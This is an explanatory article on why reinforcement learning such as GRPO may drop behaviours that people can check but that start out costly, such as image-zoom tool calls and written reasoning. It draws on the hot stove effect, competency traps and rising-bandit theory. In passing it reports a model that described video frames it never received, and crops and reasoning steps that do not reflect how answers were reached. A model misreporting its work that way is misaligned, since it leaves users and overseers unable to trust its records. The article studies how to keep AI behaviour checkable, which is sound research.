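# How reinforcement learning abandons initially costly but overseeable behaviours

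## What reinforcement learning rewards, and which behaviours people can check

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts at a task and making high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. Developers use it to teach language models mathematics, coding and the use of tools. The system tries methods that score badly less often, so it can drop a method that would have become the better one with practice. For example, a model asked about an image can answer from the whole picture, or it can first call a tool that crops and enlarges one region. Using the tool leaves a record of where the model zoomed in, which a direct answer does not. Someone who doubts what the model reports about a small sign in a street scene can then open the crop and see whether the sign is there.

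Models often fail when they first try to zoom in on an image. In *Pixel Reasoner*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, instructions for two tools, one that crops an image and one that picks frames out of a video. Before any training with the tools, the model used one in 20.2% of its attempts. Of those attempts, 40.6% ran into an error, 36.2% gave a wrong answer and 23.2% gave a right one. Attempts that relied on text alone were right 49.5% of the time. The comparison is rough, because the model chose when to use a tool and may have done so on harder questions. But the basic training reward counted only right answers, and attempts with tools were right less often by 26 percentage points.

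The worry that a learner in this position gives up too early comes from research on people and organisations. Applying it to behaviours that people value because they can check them is an inference, and experiments on language models test only parts of it.

### How training scores a group of attempts

A model's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the policy, including the reasoning and tool calls before the final answer. The *reward* is a number that scores the rollout. Su and colleagues start from the simplest kind, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, adds a reward for putting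 the reasoning between designated tags.

How good a reward is depends on what the policy usually gets on the same question, since a right answer to an easy question is unremarkable. Training therefore subtracts a *baseline*, an estimate of that usual reward, to get the *advantage*. The update makes the rollout's tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

Older methods train a second model, about as large as the policy, to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It samples several rollouts of one prompt and takes their average reward as the baseline:

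advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. DeepSeekMath used groups of 64 rollouts per prompt, DeepSeek-R1 used 16, and Su and colleagues used eight. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls GRPO the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models, and developers have since extended it to models that call tools over many turns.

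In an invented group of eight rollouts, with rates close to those Su and colleagues measured, six answer in text and three of those are right. The other two zoom in, and both answer wrongly. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484.

| Rollouts in the group | Reward each | Advantage each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 answer in text, correctly | 1 | +1.29 |
| 3 answer in text, wrongly | 0 | −0.77 |
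| 2 zoom in, then answer wrongly | 0 | −0.77 |

The text rollouts average +0.26 and the zooming rollouts −0.77, so the update makes the policy less likely to zoom on questions like this one. The calculation doesn't depend on why the zooms failed. One call may have contained impossible coordinates, and the other may have enlarged the right spot before the model misread it, but the update lowers the probability of both calls' tokens in the same way. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) makes the same point about tool calls in general: a call that worked is rewarded or penalised according to the final answer, which may come several turns later.

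If one of the two zooms had been right, four of the eight rollouts would have succeeded. Each success would have had an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so zooming and text would have had the same average advantage. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the question yields no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) describes this limitation as most evident on questions that are far too easy or far too hard. Such questions are common. Su and colleagues saw the share of questions with no signal climb to 90% during training, until they began reusing older rollouts that still carried a signal.

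The scoring is also relative throughout, so a zoom that has improved from 23% to 40% still scores lower on average than text answers at 50%.

### What a checker gains

A behaviour is *overseeable* if it leaves something that a person or a program can check. Examples include formal proofs, runnable code, citations, logged tool calls and written working, though some are much more useful to the person checking than others.

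Formal proofs can be checked most thoroughly. A proof-checking program goes through every step, and if the steps hold, it doesn't matter how the model found them. Someone still has to make sure that the formal theorem is the one people cared about. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) lists DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, which writes such proofs, among GRPO's successes. Code can be checked somewhat less thoroughly. Anyone can rerun it, and a program can test it against prepared cases, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, but code that passes every prepared case may still fail on the next one. A citation lets the reader open the source and see whether it supports the claim. A logged tool call shows what the model requested and what came back.

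Written working is the loosest of these records. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measures its *legibility*, which is whether a person can follow the text, and its *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. Emmons and colleagues had a language model grade the working of five reasoning models on hard questions that those models had answered correctly, and all five scored above 95% on both measures. They left out easy questions, where the working may be a rationalisation after the fact. They also did not measure *faithfulness*, which is whether the text reflects the process that actually produced the answer, because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to make the comparison.

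A step in a model's reasoning can be easy to read yet have no effect on its answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model from successive points in its solution to a competition geometry problem and recorded how often it reached the same final answer. Two of its self-checks read almost alike. When the model resolved to look again at the problem set-up, the frequency did not change, but when it questioned the coordinates of one point, it found a sign error and the frequency rose from about 52% to about 94%. Du and colleagues also had other language models identify the steps that mattered from the text alone. The more capable ones beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum possible given the measurement noise.

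Crops can mislead in the same way. In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model judge whether any of the crops behind each correct answer on V*, a benchmark of questions about small objects in large images, showed the object in question. For a zooming model named DeepEyes, 57% of the correct answers passed, compared with 43% for Pixel-Reasoner, the model that Su and colleagues eventually trained. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) replaced every crop with a random one from elsewhere in the picture, and Pixel-Reasoner's accuracy on V* fell only from 84.8% to 82.7%. In *When Should a VLM Look?*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the crop from each call raised the probability of the right answer, compared both with answering at once and with using random patches of the same image. On V*, 68.1% of Pixel-Reasoner's calls failed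 at least one of those comparisons.

Crops matter more for some other models and on harder questions. The accuracy of Mini-o3, another zooming model, fell from 87.8% to 23.6% when Wang and colleagues swapped its crops. Part of that drop came from the model requesting crops until it hit its limit, but accuracy stayed well below normal even when they forced it to answer. In *VisualNeedle*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 questions about crowded scenes in which a look at the whole image is not enough. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 56.0% of them correctly with a crop tool, 16.3% without one, and 12.0% when every crop came back black. On V*, it still scored 84.3% with black crops.

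So the model relied on the crops when it had no other way to get the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) makes a matching distinction for written reasoning, between models' propensity to write it out and the necessity of doing so. This distinction should affect which behaviours survive training, since reward does not protect a habit that adds nothing to the score. It also affects how much people lose when a behaviour they can check disappears. If Pixel-Reasoner stopped zooming on V*, a checker would lose many records, but many of them had little to do with the answers.

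### Why training may drop a behaviour

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model rewarded only for accuracy often skips its tools and guesses from the original image. This observation fits three explanations.

Zooming may be *permanently costly*, meaning that it earns less than the direct answer even once the model has mastered it. Dropping it is then correct by the learner's only standard, which is reward. If people still want the behaviour, the reward leaves out something they value, and they will have to accept less of what it currently measures. DeepSeek-R1 may contain a small example. An earlier version, rewarded only for right answers and for the tags, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one piece of reasoning. DeepSeek then added a reward for staying in one language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.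 We don't know whether longer training would have removed this loss, so calling the behaviour permanently costly is a guess.

Zooming may instead be *initially costly*, earning less reward than its rival at first and more after enough practice. Dropping it would then reduce the learner's total reward, at least if enough training remains to make up for the reward lost during practice. Su and colleagues argue that zooming is such a case, because a model that earned a bonus for using the tools ended up more accurate than one that did not. But *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) finds that most of the improvement from training also appears when the model has no crop tool, and that training did more to stop the tool from doing harm than to make it useful. Better accuracy after a period of zooming is therefore weak evidence that the model has become better at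 zooming.

The remaining possibility is that training abandons a behaviour through bad luck. Suppose zooming were exactly as good as text and succeeded half the time. If two rollouts in a group of eight used zooming, both would fail in one group out of four, and the update would usually make zooming less likely. A run of such groups early in training could make it rare. This is more likely when a behaviour's reward varies more and when it is tried less often. Once the behaviour is rare, it produces few new results that could reverse the decline, a problem known in research on human learning as the hot stove effect. Abandoning zooming would again be a mistake by the learner's own standard, although in this case zooming would not have needed to improve with practice.

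The only way to tell these cases apart is to make the model keep practising the behaviour and measure the reward it earns. A permanently costly behaviour always earns less than the alternative, an initially costly one earns less at first but more later, and an unlucky one was competitive from the start. A record of how often the model used its tools is not enough on its own to distinguish them.

### Why checkable behaviours might start behind

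An overseeable behaviour often requires a format that a direct answer does not. In Su and colleagues' set-up, for example, the model must crop an image by writing a structured call that gives the image's number and four coordinates inside the picture. They suggest that the early failures occur because such operations are "likely" missing from standard training data, which is a reasonable guess, but they did not test it.

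Extra steps also give extra chances to fail. If a task takes five steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, all five succeed only 77% of the time. An error in one step can also affect later ones. In one rollout that Su and colleagues print, a request for video frames returned an error message, and the model then described the frames as if it had received them.

Hou and colleagues found a similar disadvantage with code. When they began reinforcement learning on ordinary instruction-following models such as Qwen2.5-VL, rollouts that used code to manipulate the image were correct less often than direct answers, and the models soon came to use only text.

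The best evidence that practice is behind such gaps comes from DeepSeekMath, which also shows how easily they can reverse. DeepSeek trained small models, with 1.3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of text, then tested how well they solved school mathematics problems by writing out the solution or by writing a Python program to compute it. People can check both kinds of answer, so the comparison isolates familiarity fairly well. After training on mathematics alone, the model solved 20.5% of problems in writing and 11.4% with Python. With a large quantity of code mixed into the training text, it solved 17.6% in writing and 19.7% with Python. Written solutions would therefore have succeeded more often at the start of a reinforcement learning run from the mathematics-only model, while programs would have succeeded slightly more often at the start of a run from the other.

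Whether a behaviour starts at a disadvantage therefore depends on the model and the task, and has to be measured. On VisualNeedle, the crop tool raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score by about 40 points, but raised that of Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open model, by only about three. Written reasoning has sometimes had no visible disadvantage. In the first stage of DeepSeek's work, the model's reasoning grew steadily longer under reinforcement learning while its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although no reward depended on length. However, the model was not entirely free to stop writing out its reasoning, because it was prompted to reason before answering and part of its reward depended on the tags around the reasoning.

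## The hot stove effect: why early bad results go uncorrected

The *hot stove effect* is a bias that arises because a learner samples an option less after judging it bad, and so corrects its underestimates less often than its overestimates. An unlucky start can therefore make a good behaviour rare. The name comes from Mark Twain's *Following the Equator* (1897), in which a cat that sits down on a hot stove-lid sensibly learns never to do that again, "but also she will never sit down on a cold one anymore". *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) built a theory of learning in people and organisations around this remark.

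*The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, uses restaurants as its example. Suppose someone's first meal at a good restaurant happens to be poor. She concludes that the restaurant is worse than it is and goes elsewhere. A second meal would probably have been better, because unusually bad results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). But she never goes back, so she doesn't correct her opinion. If the first meal had been unusually good, she would have returned, eaten a few ordinary meals and lowered her opinion to roughly the right level. She is also unlikely to notice her mistake, because her meals at other restaurants don't reveal it.

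Denrell and March showed that repeating what has worked is enough to make people and organisations seem averse to risk and resistant to change. They offered this as an alternative to the usual explanation, which is that people and organisations dislike uncertainty. Repeating what has worked puts any option that may at first look worse than it is at a disadvantage, and they found that this includes both risky and novel options. A novel option whose payoff rises with use is at a further disadvantage, because its early results are poor even without bad luck.

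### How one bad result can be enough

In Denrell and March's model, a learner repeatedly chooses between a safe option that always pays 10 and a risky one that pays 10 on average, with a standard deviation of 10. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* (2023) reuses the model to study people who move in and out of running their own companies, and sets out its rules. The learner picks the risky option with probability p, which starts at 0.5. It compares each payoff with an *aspiration level*, the line between a satisfactory result and a disappointing one. The aspiration level starts at 10 and moves halfway towards the latest payoff after every choice. The probability then changes as follows:

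- If the risky option satisfies or the safe one disappoints, the new p is p + 0.4(1 − p).
- If the risky option disappoints or the safe one satisfies, the new p is 0.6p.
- If the payoff is very close to the aspiration level, p stays the same.

Suppose the learner tries the risky option first and gets 2. A payoff that low or lower turns up about one time in five. If the learner then picks the safe option, as it probably will, the next few periods look like this:

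| Period | Choice | Payoff | Aspiration level | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Risky | 2 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 2 | Safe | 10 | 6 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Safe | 10 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 4 | Safe | 10 | 9 | 0.06 |
| 5 | Safe | 10 | 9.5 | 0.04 |

The bad payoff lowers p directly. It also lowers the aspiration level, so the safe option's ordinary 10 now counts as a success and p falls further each time the learner gets it. An equally lucky first payoff of 18 would have had a less lasting effect. It would have raised p to 0.7 and the aspiration level to 14. The learner would then probably have tried the risky option again, with about a two-in-three chance of a payoff below 14, which would have lowered p to 0.42.

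*A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* reports simulations of this model in which no learner returned to the risky option after settling on the safe one, although both had the same average payoff.

The learner in this model has only a probability, p, and an aspiration level against which it compares results. It keeps no estimate of what either option is worth, so it resembles a language model in training more closely than a learner that forms beliefs would. The aspiration level serves roughly the same purpose as a baseline. But a GRPO baseline comes from other rollouts of the same prompt, whereas the aspiration level comes from the learner's own past, and a single result in this model can shift p by 20 percentage points. We therefore can't use the simulations to estimate how often training drops a good behaviour.

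### Looking risk averse without disliking risk

These rules don't penalise variable payoffs, yet the learner's choices look risk averse. Even a learner that follows the best possible policy, rather than these crude rules, can end up looking risk averse.

Suppose a familiar option succeeds half the time. An unfamiliar one is equally likely to have a success rate of 75% or 25%, so on average it also succeeds half the time. A learner that knows these odds and maximizes reward over a long future should start with the unfamiliar option, because it can keep the option if it does well and drop it if it doesn't. The learner should drop it once failures outnumber successes by some number m, which is larger if the learner gives more weight to later rewards. After that, it gets no new results that could change its estimate of the option, so it never returns.

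If the unfamiliar option is bad, failures will eventually outnumber successes by m. If it is good, this still happens with probability (1/3)^m. The learner therefore ends up with the familiar option with probability

1/2 + 1/2 × (1/3)^m

which is 67% if m is 1 and 56% if m is 2. A learner that could see from the start which kind of option it had would choose the familiar one exactly 50% of the time. The excess consists entirely of good options that the learner dropped after an unlucky run. It makes no lasting errors in the other direction to offset them, because it never keeps a bad option for good.

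Whether learners come to avoid or prefer risk depends on how the payoffs are distributed. If a risky option nearly always yields slightly more than the safe one but very occasionally yields far less, most learners will not yet have experienced the very low payoff, and they may come to prefer the risky option.

So even a well-designed learner can wrongly abandon an option. Retrying an option with a poor record tends to reduce reward, and past some point more trials are no longer worthwhile. But the learner in this example considers only its own reward. If people have another reason to want an option, such as being able to check the work, even a perfect reward maximiser may discard good options more often than people would like.

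### When a bad start only reduces sampling

The models so far let the learner avoid an option entirely, but learners often just choose it less. A firm that prefers graduates of one university may still hire a few from another when too few of its preferred candidates accept. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias persists in such cases. This matters for language models because a policy can make a behaviour rare without ever giving it a probability of zero.

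In his main example, an option's payoffs follow a normal distribution with a true mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The learner draws two payoffs in the first period. In the second, it draws ten more if the average of those two is positive, but only one more if it is negative. It then takes the unweighted average of all the payoffs it has drawn.

If a learner's first two draws average +1, they sum to 2. The ten later draws add zero on average, so the final average should be about 2/12, or 0.17. If the first two draws average −1, the learner takes only one more, and its final average should be about −2/3, or −0.67. The two starts are equally likely and equally far from the true mean of zero, but the bad start leaves an error four times as large.

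Over all possible starts, the expected final average is −0.141. Denrell reports that 58.7% of the final averages fall below the true mean. That figure apparently comes from a simulation, since an exact calculation gives 58.5%. About 80% of the learners that start below the mean also finish below it, compared with 37% of those that start above it.

For any numbers of draws, the expected average is

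−[σ√k / √(2π)] × [(h − l) / ((k + l)(k + h))] × e^(−c²k / 2σ²)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the payoffs and k is the number of first draws. The learner takes h more draws if the average of these draws is above a cutoff c, and l more if it is below.

The first bracket measures the amount of luck in the early results. In the example it is 0.564, the amount that lucky starts add to the first-period total, averaged over all learners. Unlucky starts subtract the same amount.

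The second bracket equals 1/(k + l) − 1/(k + h), the difference between an early draw's weight in the final average after a bad start and its weight after a good start. These weights are 1/3 and 1/12. Lucky starts therefore add 0.047 to the expected average and unlucky ones subtract 0.188, for a net effect of −0.141.

The last factor equals 1 when the cutoff is at the option's true mean, and shrinks as the two move apart, because nearly all learners then fall on the same side of the cutoff and take the same number of draws. With a cutoff one standard deviation from the mean, the bias shrinks to −0.052. If the cutoff represents a rival option's reward, the bias is largest when the two options are about equally good.

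The bias is proportional to σ, so raising σ from 1 to 5 changes it from −0.141 to −0.705. More first draws generally make it smaller. When σ is 1, taking eight first draws instead of two would reduce it from −0.141 to −0.063.

If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, two behaviours that succeed equally often have exactly the same variance, so variance can't explain why training would drop zooming and keep text answers. An overseeable behaviour could still be at risk if the model tries it less often early in training. Qwen2.5-VL used a tool in only about a fifth of its attempts before Su and colleagues trained it, which would make its first results with tools much noisier than its results with text.

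Denrell also proves more general versions. With any distribution of payoffs, including right-or-wrong rewards, the expected final average equals

true mean + covariance(first average, weight of the first average in the final one)

If the learner samples more after better starts, good first averages get less weight in the final average than bad ones. This negative covariance between the first average and its weight makes the final average too low on average. If the payoffs also have a symmetric distribution with a single peak, more than half of all learners end up with an estimate below the true mean.

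The result also holds for a learner that gives recent payoffs more weight. Suppose its belief moves a fraction b of the way towards each new payoff. After n more draws, the old belief keeps a weight of (1 − b)^n. If b is 0.5, a bad first impression keeps half its weight after one more draw and less than a thousandth after ten.

### Learners that allow for small samples

One objection is that a sensible learner would trust an average of three draws less than an average of twelve. A Bayesian learner does this. It starts with a *prior* (a distribution over how good options tend to be) and updates it by the rules of probability. Denrell shows that this removes the bias in one sense. Averaged over all learners, the final belief equals the mean of the prior, however the learners decide how much to sample. This is because a learner that expects its next results to lower its belief on average should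 already have lowered it.

Most of these learners nevertheless end up with a belief below the prior mean. Denrell keeps the rule of two draws followed by either ten more or one more, and lets the options' true means vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. When payoffs vary around those means with a standard deviation of 1, 53.4% of the learners finish with a negative belief. When that standard deviation is 5, 57.7% do.

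The average belief can be zero even though 53.4% of beliefs are negative, because the positive beliefs are stronger. Learners that started badly have seen only three payoffs, so their beliefs stay fairly close to zero. Those that started well have seen twelve, which can justify a belief further from zero. For the average to be zero, the positive beliefs must be on average about 15% further from zero than the negative ones.

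Denrell describes this as most learners underestimating the option, but the comparison is with the average option, which may differ from the one a particular learner faces. In this normal case, a Bayesian learner is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate its own option, whatever its sampling rule. Most such learners would still rate their option as worse than average.

Judgments can be systematically wrong even if people process their information perfectly and know how selectively they gathered it, as Le Mens and Denrell (2011) found in a model of how people judge one another. The errors arise when the search is "interested", meaning that people choose what to sample partly for what they will get out of it. Someone who knows she has tried the restaurant only once can hold her low opinion less firmly, but she still doesn't know whether the next meal would have been good.

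### When the bias shrinks or disappears

Denrell's formula also covers other sampling rules. The rows below all use his two first draws and a standard deviation of 1, and differ only in the sampling rule that follows those draws. The second row is his own example.

| More draws after a good start | More draws after a bad start | Expected average | Share below the true mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −0.235 | 68.3% |
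| 10 | 1 | −0.141 | 58.5% |
| 100 | 10 | −0.041 | 54.5% |
| 1,000 | 100 | −0.005 | 51.5% |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 10 | +0.141 | 41.5% |

In the first row, the learner takes no more draws after a bad start. A single extra draw removes 40% of the resulting bias. In the next two rows, the learner still takes ten times as many draws after a good start as after a bad one, but the bias nearly vanishes because 10 or 100 draws are enough to outweigh two unlucky ones.

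This is why the bias disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling the option after a bad start. If the learner took unlimited draws after a good start but still only one after a bad start, the bias would grow from −0.141 to −0.188.

The last row shows the reverse rule, where the learner investigates bad starts more thoroughly than good ones. This learner ends up too optimistic because its lucky first results go unchecked.

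If the learner takes the same number of draws whatever it saw first, as in the fifth row, there is no bias. Sometimes circumstances fix the number of draws in this way. *Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) argues that bad first impressions last longer than good ones because we tend to avoid people we dislike. A bad impression is more likely to change if we see the person often anyway. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* applies this to in-group bias. A person keeps meeting members of her own group whether she likes them or not, so her unfairly bad impressions of them tend to improve. She has fewer chances to correct such impressions of outsiders, so she can end up favouring her own group even if she judges everyone by the same standard.

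The cause of the bias also disappears if the learner sees the payoff the other option would have given, because its choice then affects only the payoff it receives, not what it learns. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* accordingly links the bias to situations in which people see only the payoffs they obtained.

Other people's experience is a weaker substitute. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* changed the model so that a disappointed learner looked at how a second learner had just fared. In 61 of 500 runs, a learner that had given up the risky option later returned to it, compared with none when learners relied on their own results. Although the risky option was not better, these learners returned to it when the second learner no longer seemed especially satisfied with the safe option and their own aspirations were still above what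 the safe option yielded.

People may also see only a selection of others' results. If they mostly notice successes, they see too few of risky options' failures, and the bias reverses to favour risk. Online reviews can repeat the original problem on a larger scale. If shoppers avoid poorly rated products and only buyers write reviews, a product with an undeserved bad rating gets few new reviews to correct it. Pooling many people's experience does not help much if they all use the same record to decide what to try.

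A language model in training is mostly like the learner that sees only its own payoffs. If none of the rollouts in a group zoomed in, the update contains no evidence about how well zooming would have done on that question. But the model produces many rollouts, so a behaviour that falls from 20% of attempts to 5% may still be tried thousands more times. By Denrell's reasoning, that could be enough to correct an unlucky start, though correction would be much less likely if the behaviour fell to one attempt in a million. Denrell and March note that slower or less precise adaptation weakens the bias, although the learner then stays longer with options that really are poor.

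## Options that improve with practice

Some options are poor at first and become good only with use. Their early results are accurate, but the learner wrongly treats them as permanent. More samples can correct an unlucky start for an option that was good all along, but a few more trials don't correct this mistake. They may even entrench it, because each one confirms that the option is still worse than its rival.

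### The cost of catching up

Suppose a learner can do a task in two ways. A direct method always gives a reward of 0.6. A practised method gives 0.3 on first use, and its reward rises by 0.01 with each further use, up to 0.9. Assume the learner sees these rewards exactly, so that luck plays no part.

| Uses | Latest payoff, practised method | Total, practised method | Total, direct method |
|---|---|---|---|
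| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 3.45 | 6.00 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 13.35 | 18.00 |
| 61 | 0.90 | 36.60 | 36.60 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 71.70 | 60.00 |

The practised method's reward per use catches up with the direct method's after 30 uses. By then its total reward is 4.65 lower, a shortfall called its *practice deficit*. It makes up the deficit by use 61, and after 100 uses its total is 71.7, compared with 60 for the direct method.

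A greedy learner tries each method once and then sticks with the better one. It gets payoffs of 0.6 and 0.3, so it never retries the method that improves with practice. Occasional exploration helps, but very slowly. If the learner retried that method once every 100 rounds, it would need about 3,200 rounds to get a payoff above 0.6 from it. If it judged each method by its average payoff, it would need about 6,200 rounds for the average to rise above 0.6, because the early payoffs would lower the average.

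If a method starts a distance g behind its rival and gains r per use, its practice deficit is

g² / 2r + g / 2

Doubling the gain per use in the example roughly halves the deficit, to 2.4. Halving the initial gap cuts the deficit by about three quarters, to 1.2, because the gap then closes after fewer uses and the method loses less on each.

Whether the practice is worthwhile also depends on the learner's goal. Over 50 uses, the practised method would yield a total reward of 27.25 and the direct method 30, but by the end the practised method would yield 0.79 per use instead of 0.6. A firm that has to cover its costs every month may care most about the total. The developers of a language model mostly care how well the finished model works, so they could reasonably accept a lower total reward over the course of training.

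### The competency trap

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) describes how organisations get stuck with a method. An organisation learns which procedures to use while also getting better at the ones it is using. In the paper's example, a firm settles on one software system and its staff become skilled with it. The results of any procedure therefore reflect both its potential and the firm's current skill with it. In a *competency trap*, an inferior procedure gives good results, so the organisation keeps using it and never gets enough experience with a superior one to make it rewarding to use.

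The improvement can be large and regular. Levitt and March cite research on aircraft production from the 1930s and 1940s, which found that labour costs fell roughly according to the rule

cost of the nth airframe = cost of the first × n^(−a)

For instance, if a were 0.32, each doubling of output would cut the labour per airframe by about 20%. The first few airframes would bring most of the savings, and later ones would bring less and less.

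The direct method in the example above never improves, but in a competency trap the familiar method usually improves too, so switching later means losing more reward. Suppose the direct method's reward rose by 0.001 per use, up to 0.75. It would reach 0.75 after 150 uses, while the neglected method would still start at 0.3. Catching up would then take 45 uses, with a total loss of 10.35 in reward, more than twice the original deficit.

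In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) argued that organisations that learn from their results tend to refine what they already do. Getting better at an activity makes it more likely to be rewarded, so the organisation does it more and improves further. The returns from trying something new are less certain and arrive later. An organisation can therefore become so skilled at an inferior activity that it does not take up better ones.

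Levinthal and March (1993) add in *The Myopia of Learning* that success in one part of a system reduces the pressure to improve the others. For example, if sales staff can make up for a weak product, the firm has less reason to improve it. By analogy, a model that gets better at reading whole images has less to gain from learning to zoom.

Levitt and March expect organisations to abandon a familiar procedure if a new one has much greater potential, so not all of them are trapped. They also say that an organisation is more likely to settle on the wrong procedure if it is quick to choose between procedures, and less likely to if it quickly gets better at a new one. In the example, these two speeds of learning would correspond to how soon the learner drops the practised method and how much it gains per use.

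This part of the theory rests mainly on argument and illustration. Levitt and March mention the standard typewriter keyboard and the petrol engine, but don't measure how much better the alternatives would have been after equal practice. March ran simulations in which 50 people and their organisation learned from one another about 30 facts. The organisation ended up knowing more if its members were slow to adopt its beliefs, because it could learn only from people who disagreed with it. That supports the warning about converging too quickly, but the simulated people don't get better with practice, so the simulations don't test the competency trap.

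### Why foresight does not remove the bias

*Revisiting the competency trap* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2020) shows that even a learner that plans ahead can fall into the trap. A rational learner that follows the best possible strategy for balancing exploration against immediate reward still comes to prefer options that start high and decline with practice over options of identical expected value that start low and rise.

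One proposed explanation for the bias against options that improve with practice is that learners correct overestimates more reliably than underestimates. A learner keeps using an option whose rewards start high, so it finds out when they decline, but it may abandon an option whose rewards start low before they improve.

A made-up example shows why foresight doesn't help. A learner has 100 rounds, and its direct method gives a reward of 0.6 per round. It tries an unfamiliar method that could be an early peaker, which gives 1 for its first 50 uses and 0.4 after that, or a late bloomer, which gives 0.4 for its first 50 uses and 1 after that. Used for all 100 rounds, either would give a total of 70, compared with 60 for the direct method. But some methods never change. The learner knows that 40% of methods that start at 0.4 are late bloomers and the other 60% stay at 0.4.

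If the first use yields 1, the learner continues with the method. If the method is an early peaker, the learner discovers this on use 51, loses 0.2 in that round and returns to the direct method. If the first use yields 0.4, the learner would need 50 more uses to find out whether the method is a dud or a late bloomer. That trial would lose 10 if the method were a dud and bring a net gain of 10.2 if it were a late bloomer. With a 40% chance of a late bloomer, the trial loses 1.9 on average, so the learner is right to give up after one use.

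The learner therefore uses an early peaker 51 times and a late bloomer once, although both yield the same total reward over 100 uses. It takes later rewards into account, but it can't tell a late bloomer from a dud without accepting low rewards during the trial, and once it gives up, it never learns which one it had. Denrell calls this a rational competency trap and traces it to the same mechanism as the hot stove effect.

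Foresight makes a learner more patient when it has a long future. If the invented case lasted 1,000 rounds, with no further changes in payoff, the trial would be worthwhile even if only 3% of low starters were late bloomers. Denrell and Le Mens nevertheless conclude that many selection systems, including optimally designed ones, will be biased against late bloomers.

GRPO doesn't plan ahead in this sense, because its advantage formula has no term for what a behaviour might earn after more practice. It is therefore probably no more likely than an optimal planner to keep behaviours that start badly but improve with practice, although Denrell and Le Mens did not study language models.

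### What a learner can tell from a rising curve

Computer scientists study the same difficulty as a *bandit problem*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward from the one it chose. In a *rising bandit*, the options' expected rewards grow. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (Metelli, Trovò and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two versions. In the *restless* version, options improve over time whether or not the learner chooses them, like athletes who keep training when their coach leaves them out of a competition. In the *rested* version, an option improves only when the learner chooses it.

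The rested version is the one that can produce a competency trap. If μ(n) is an option's expected reward on its nth use, the usual definition has two conditions:

- Each use brings a gain of zero or more: γ(n) = μ(n + 1) − μ(n) ≥ 0.
- Gains never get larger: γ(n + 1) ≤ γ(n). This is *concavity*, or diminishing returns.

The practised method meets both, since it gains 0.01 per use and then nothing.

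If the learner knew in advance how each option's reward changes with use, its best plan would be to pick one option and never switch. Fiandri, Metelli and Trovò (2024), in *Rising Rested Bandits*, credit this result to Heidari, Kearns and Roth. If an option's reward never falls, its average reward over many uses is at least as high as its average over fewer. When the learner splits the rounds between two options, each option's average is therefore no higher than if it were used in every round, so the learner would do at least as well by using only the option with the higher average over all the rounds.

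Too little practice can be worse than none. If the learner split 100 rounds equally between the two methods, it would earn 57.25, less than it would get from using either one alone. The direct method earns more in total when the number of rounds, T, is below 61.

A real learner doesn't know the curves. Concavity helps because an option can't start improving faster than it did last time. After N uses, its expected reward by round t can be no higher than

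latest payoff + (t − N) × latest gain

Metelli and colleagues built an algorithm, R-ed-UCB, that calculates this upper limit for every option and chooses the option with the highest. In the running example, it would first use each method twice. The direct method's limit would stay at 0.6, since it hasn't improved, while the practised method's limit would be 0.31 + 0.01(t − 2) in round t. That limit would pass 0.6 in round 32, and the algorithm would then switch permanently to the practised method. It would earn 63.0 over 100 rounds, compared with 59.7 for the greedy learner and 71.7 for the best plan.

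That calculation assumes that the learner sees exact payoffs. If 0.3 and 0.31 were chances of getting a right answer, the learner would find out nothing about the trend from two attempts and little from 30. The expected success rate would be 37% over the first 15 attempts and 52% over the next 15, but the difference between the two observed rates would have a standard error of about 18 percentage points. The version of R-ed-UCB for noisy rewards therefore averages recent results over a window that grows as the learner uses an option more, and adds a margin for uncertainty.

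#### Limits on any algorithm

The standard measure of a learner's performance is *regret*, the reward it gives up compared with the best plan. In an ordinary bandit problem, where the options don't change, a good algorithm's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Metelli and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee this for rested options that can improve in any pattern. For every algorithm, there is a problem with two options in which its regret is at least γ_max × T / 12, where γ_max is the largest gain that a single use can bring and T is the number of rounds. The learner can't tell whether an option that has stayed flat for a long time will eventually improve, so it may waste rounds if it keeps using the option and miss the improvement if it stops.

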